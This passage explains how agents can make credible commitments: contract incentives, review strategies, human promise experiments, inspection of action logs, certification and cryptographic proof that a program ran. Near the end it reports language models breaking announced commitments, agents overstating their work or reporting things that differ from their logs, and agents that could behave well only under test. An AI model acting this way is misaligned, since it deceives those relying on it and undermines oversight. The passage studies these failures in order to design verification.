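because effort then appears only in the factor without y. A coin toss is uninformative in this sense, while a supervisor's occasional glance is not. Even a very noisy signal has some value if it is informative and free to collect, though the value may be tiny. With imperfect signals, however, the parties still do worse than they would if the recipient could see the effort itself.

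*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* calls the informativeness principle the result that economists believe to be the most robust in the study of moral hazard. The original proof, however, rests on technical assumptions, including that the provider has a single best level of effort under the contract. Holmström admits that this is very difficult to confirm except in specific problems.

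A good contract for one task can still cause problems with other tasks. Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes moving from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to models of employees with several tasks. A robot with a bonus for the gate may neglect a promise to somebody else if that promise carries no bonus.

In a one-off deal, a bonus gives the recipient a reason to expect effort, but only if the recipient knows the provider's costs. If each try costs the robot 2 instead of 1, it won't make a second try for a bonus of 1.43. The gate still opens 70% of the time, so the recipient may never find out that the bonus was too small.

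### Judging a provider on many promises at once

Agents that deal with each other indefinitely can avoid much of the cost of hidden action without a binding contract. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, proves this using what he calls review strategies, which work as follows:

1. For a block of R promises, the recipient pays a flat rate, whatever the results.
2. At the end of the block, it counts the promises that succeeded. The provider passes if the count is at least R × a − B, where a is the success rate of a provider that makes the agreed effort and B is an allowance for bad luck.
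3. If the provider passes, a new block begins.
4. If it fails, the two agents stop cooperating for a while, then begin a new block.

Flat pay protects the provider from ordinary bad luck, so the recipient doesn't have to pay it extra for bearing that risk. The provider still has a reason to work because it wants to pass the review.

The allowance B has to be large enough for honest providers to pass but small enough to keep others from slacking much. The typical effect of luck grows with the square root of R, so Radner sets B proportional to R raised to a power between 1/2 and 1. By Chebyshev's inequality, an honest provider fails the review with probability at most a(1 − a)R/B², which approaches zero as blocks get longer. B also shrinks as a share of the block. The next table uses a = 0.9 and B = R⁰·⁶, rounded to whole numbers.

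| Promises in the block | Allowance | Successes needed | Allowance as a share of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 74 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 251 | 8,749 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,981 | 896,019 | 0.4% |

A provider with a true rate of 0.8 would pass the review of 100 promises about 94% of the time but would almost never pass the review of 10,000.

Longer blocks need more patient agents. If a provider gives each round 1% less weight than the one before, a penalty 100 rounds away has 37% of its full weight, and one 10,000 rounds away has practically none. Radner proves that if both agents are patient enough, some review strategy gets them as close as they like to what they could achieve with visible effort, and neither can gain by changing its own strategy. Radner's earlier paper, *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (1981), reached a related result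 for relationships with a long but fixed number of rounds. In that result, neither agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its own strategy.

These results show that a good relationship is possible, but not that it will arise, because two agents that never cooperate are also in equilibrium. Radner assumes that luck in one round is independent of luck in the next, so his proof doesn't generally cover a provider that learns at the start about something with a lasting effect, such as a faulty switch.

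Review strategies also give little assurance about any particular promise. A provider that works hard will usually reach its quota of 74 after about 82 promises. It then has no reason to work hard on the remaining 18, so a recipient that relies on the 90th promise may get little effort. A provider that has fallen too far behind to pass has no reason to try either. Radner suggests paying the provider a share of the proceeds from successes above the quota, and making the penalty longer for larger shortfalls. He expects both to help but doesn't know whether they are the best remedy.

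If only the recipient could see the results, it could keep the count secret so that the provider wouldn't know when to relax. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that private signals of this kind can support more outcomes than public ones, but the gains are small. Under a condition on what the signals reveal, the remaining inefficiency is of the same order with private signals as with public ones. At the gate, the provider can usually see the result anyway.

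### Giving one's word

A promise that nobody can enforce shouldn't affect how a selfish provider treats a recipient it will never meet again. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested whether such a promise affects people. Pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played a game once. The first player could stay out, which gave both players $5, or trust the second. The second player could then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and have a die rolled, which gave the first player $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise.

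First players never learned what their partner had chosen, so one who got nothing couldn't tell whether the partner had decided not to roll or had rolled and been unlucky. A roll was worth $10 on average to the first player, and staying out was worth $5, so trusting was better on average only if the probability that the partner would choose to roll was above 1/2. In another version, both players got $7 if the first stayed out, which raised the threshold to 0.7.

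In some sessions, one of the players could send the other a written message before they made their choices.

| Payoff for staying out | Who could write | First player trusts | Second player rolls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | Second player | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | First player | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | Second player | 47% | 49% | 31% |

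Cooperation rose clearly only when the player with the hidden choice could write. Players who promised to roll, or otherwise said they would, did so 79% of the time, compared with 33% for those who could have written this but didn't. In the $7 version, the figures were 83% and 16%, so trusting a partner was worth about $8.30 on average if the partner had promised and $1.60 if not.

People who already meant to roll may have been more willing to promise, which would explain part of this difference. It can't explain all of it, because players did not choose whether they could write, and those who could write rolled more often overall.

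A recipient could multiply a promised probability by such a rate. A promise to roll was in effect a promise of success with probability 5/6, but only 79% of those who made it rolled, so the first player's actual chance was about 0.66. Suppose a provider at the gate also keeps 79% of its promises and does nothing when it breaks one. The recipient at location 3 should then treat a promise of 0.9 about time 2 as 0.71, which is still high enough to go left. It should treat a promise of 0.7 as 0.55, which is below 4/7, and go right. The 79% comes from students playing for a few dollars, so a recipient would need a rate for its own kind of provider.

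Charness and Dufwenberg explain the results by guilt aversion: people feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected, so a promise binds the person who makes it by raising expectations. Let τ be the probability that the second player thinks the first assigns to a roll, and let γ be the second player's sensitivity to guilt. Keeping the $14 then feels like getting 14 − 10γτ, so the second player rolls if γτ is greater than 0.4. The data fit this account, since average τ was higher among second players who rolled than among those who didn't in all five conditions. When second players could write and staying out paid $5, τ averaged 73% among those who rolled and 45% among those who didn't.

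A rival explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Charness and Dufwenberg argue against it with a statistical comparison in which second players who could write messages were no more likely to roll than those with the same estimate of τ who could only receive them. But the choice may shape the estimate, since someone who has decided to roll may assume that others expect it. Other researchers avoided this problem by telling players what their partners actually expected. In three experiments, one with hidden action, they found almost no relationship between those expectations and generosity. Another experiment separated promises from the expectations they create, and its results suggest that people want to keep a promise for its own sake.

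*Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) provides evidence on the other side. It replaced the free-form messages with a single ready-made promise that players could send or withhold, and players behaved much as if they could send no message at all. If players were held back mainly by a reluctance to break their word, the ready-made promise should have worked too.

Why promises work is therefore still disputed, but the effect itself seems better supported. Other researchers repeated the experiment under a double-blind procedure, to rule out that players kept promises to impress an outsider, and their results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results. A time and a probability sent in a fixed format look more like the ready-made promise than a personal message, so a recipient shouldn't assume that sending them makes a provider more reliable.

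### Whether language models do what they announce

The six games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* each had a public announcement stage. In one, everyone suffers a large loss unless somebody volunteers for a task that lowers their own payoff. In another, each player takes up to five fish from a lake that collapses if the total catch is too large. The model saw every player's announcement, including its own, and then privately chose an action, with no penalty for acting differently from what it had announced.

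Most of the nine models deviated in 54% to 68% of scenarios, and the average differed by only about one percentage point between groups of three and five. In the games with two actions, the models took over 70% of their opportunities to gain by deviating. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors.

These figures are weaker evidence about promises than they first seem, because the models didn't write the announcements. Shi and colleagues assigned them to cover every combination. A model that ignored its announcement would match it half the time in the three games with two actions, and one time in six in the three games with six. If every game counts equally, such a model would deviate about 67% of the time. The actual rate of 56.6% is not much lower, so the assigned announcements seem to have influenced the models' actions only weakly.

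Some deviations also help everybody. If all the players have announced that they won't volunteer, one that volunteers anyway breaks its word but saves the group. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they came up with themselves. That is plausible, but people treated ready-made promises very differently from their own, and models might too.

Models made their own announcements in the ten-round repeated games of *When Agents Lie*. Some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. This produced a payoff gap in the first round that lasted through all ten, so repeated play alone did not correct the problem. Two agents from different developers should therefore establish what a commitment means to each of them before either relies on it.

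### What an inspector has to see

Durfee and Singh (2016) note that in disputes about medical care in the United States, an unbiased expert often steps through a doctor's decisions to judge whether each was appropriate. They suggest that a certifying body could evaluate and approve how a software agent makes decisions.

An expert who reads a log of an agent's actions can detect slack much sooner than someone who sees only outcomes. Consider again a robot that promises 0.9 but leaves after one try. Its log looks like an honest robot's unless the first try fails, which happens three times in ten, and then the log shows the robot leaving. A reviewer who reads every log has a 94% chance of catching the robot within eight promises. An observer who sees only the gate needs about 20 promises for an 80% chance.

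A reviewer still can't tell from the log alone whether a robot acted in good faith. A robot that chooses at random can keep a promise of 0.9 while leaving after 1 in 21 failures, or a promise of 0.8 while leaving after 11 in 21. If the reviewer sees it leave once, they need to know its policy, or at least how it made the random choice, to tell whether it broke its promise.

The reviewer doesn't need to read every log. Holmström points out that the parties can save money by investigating only after a bad result, or at random. Take the provider that values money at its square root. The recipient could offer a flat 100 and pay nothing if a log shows that the provider slacked. Suppose logs always reveal slack, and the reviewer examines half of the cases in which the gate stays shut. The gate stays shut with probability 0.2 when the provider slacks, so a provider that slacks loses its pay with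 probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its average satisfaction falls from 10 to 9, which is what it would get by working. Examining slightly more than half of those cases therefore makes working the better choice.

An inspector would examine about 5% of an honest provider's promises, and the recipient would save 9 per promise compared with paying for results, so inspection is worthwhile if each examination costs less than about 180, almost twice the provider's pay. This calculation depends on accurate, complete logs. *Empty Commitments* cites other work from 2026 on agents that overstate how much work they have done, or whose reports differ from the logs of their actions. An inspector should therefore get the log from the system that carries out the actions rather than from the agent's own account. A language model's written reasoning is useful additional evidence, but it can omit or misstate what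 led to the model's choice.

A certifying body has a harder job than a reviewer because it has to approve the policy before the agent uses it. It must judge what the agent would do in situations that have not yet come up, and how the agent would re-plan when it learns something new. Even experts can get this wrong. For example, a body that accepted the 2016 proof for CCIMR would have certified a re-planning method that can break commitments.

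If a policy is too complicated to analyse, the certifier can test it in a simulator. About 3,500 runs would measure a success rate near 0.9 to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Few recipients will see that many promises from one provider. But the result depends on how often the simulator's designers think the real switch works. An agent that can tell a test from real use could also behave well only in the test.

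### Agents that read each other's code

Programs can sometimes inspect each other without a certifier, as in Tennenholtz's 2004 model. Suppose the provider and the recipient agree on a payment of 3.5 for an attempt to open the gate, and each submits this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep my side of the deal. Otherwise, do nothing."

Both programs then keep the deal, and each agent gains 0.5. If one agent rewrites its program to cheat, the texts no longer match, so the other program does nothing and the cheating agent gains nothing. Neither agent can benefit by changing its program, even though they meet only once and no court enforces the deal.

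Comparing texts is so strict that two honest programs would refuse to cooperate if they differed by a single space. A more flexible program could try to predict what the other will do, but no general method can predict the behaviour of every possible program. The flexible program would therefore have to refuse some partners that would have cooperated, or risk trusting some that would not.

Code is also a poor guide to how an agent built on a language model will behave. The readable part may be little more than instructions and a loop that calls the model. Most of the agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers inside the model, which nobody can read as a list of rules.

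Even when the code is simple, the recipient learns from it what the provider will do but not how likely the provider is to succeed. To work out that probability, the recipient would have to do the planning that a commitment is supposed to spare it. A certifier could do the calculation once and give every recipient only the time and the probability. Certification would also let the provider keep its code private.

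### Proof that a program ran

A certificate is useful only if the provider runs the program that the certifier examined. The provider can commit to a program by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from the program's text. Finding a different program with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so other agents can notice if the provider later switches programs. The fingerprint doesn't have to reveal what the program does.

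The provider must then show that this program ran. It can give a mathematical proof that the program with the published fingerprint produced a certain output from certain inputs. The proof can keep the program and inputs secret, but producing it usually takes far more computation than running the program. Alternatively, the provider can use a processor that signs a statement identifying the program loaded in its protected area. This adds much less computation, but the recipient has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip.

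Both methods verify which program ran, but not whether its policy meets the promised probability. Suppose a provider proves that its robot ran the program "try the switch, and try once more if that fails". That program meets a promised probability of 0.9 if the switch works 70% of the time but not if it works 40% of the time, and the proof looks the same in either case.

The provider might also feed the program false information. If a sensor wrongly reports that the gate is already open, the correct program will stop without trying the switch, and the proof will still be valid. Proof that the program ordered a second try also doesn't show that the robot's arm moved. So the recipient would need trustworthy sensors as well as a trustworthy program.

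Random choices create another loophole. After a failure, the robot that promised 0.8 has to try again with probability 10/21. If the provider can run the program several times and choose which run to use, it can always pick one in which the robot leaves, and the chance of an open gate falls to 0.7. To prevent this, each agent can fix a secret number in advance and reveal it only when the program makes a random choice. The two numbers together determine the choice, so neither agent can control it alone.

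If a certifier has approved the policy, the provider has proved that the policy ran, and the sensors are reliable, repeated failures are more likely to come from a mistaken model of the world than from bad faith. Even a short record of outcomes can reveal such a mistake. If the certifier believed the switch worked 70% of the time but the true figure is 40%, roughly a dozen promises will usually be enough.
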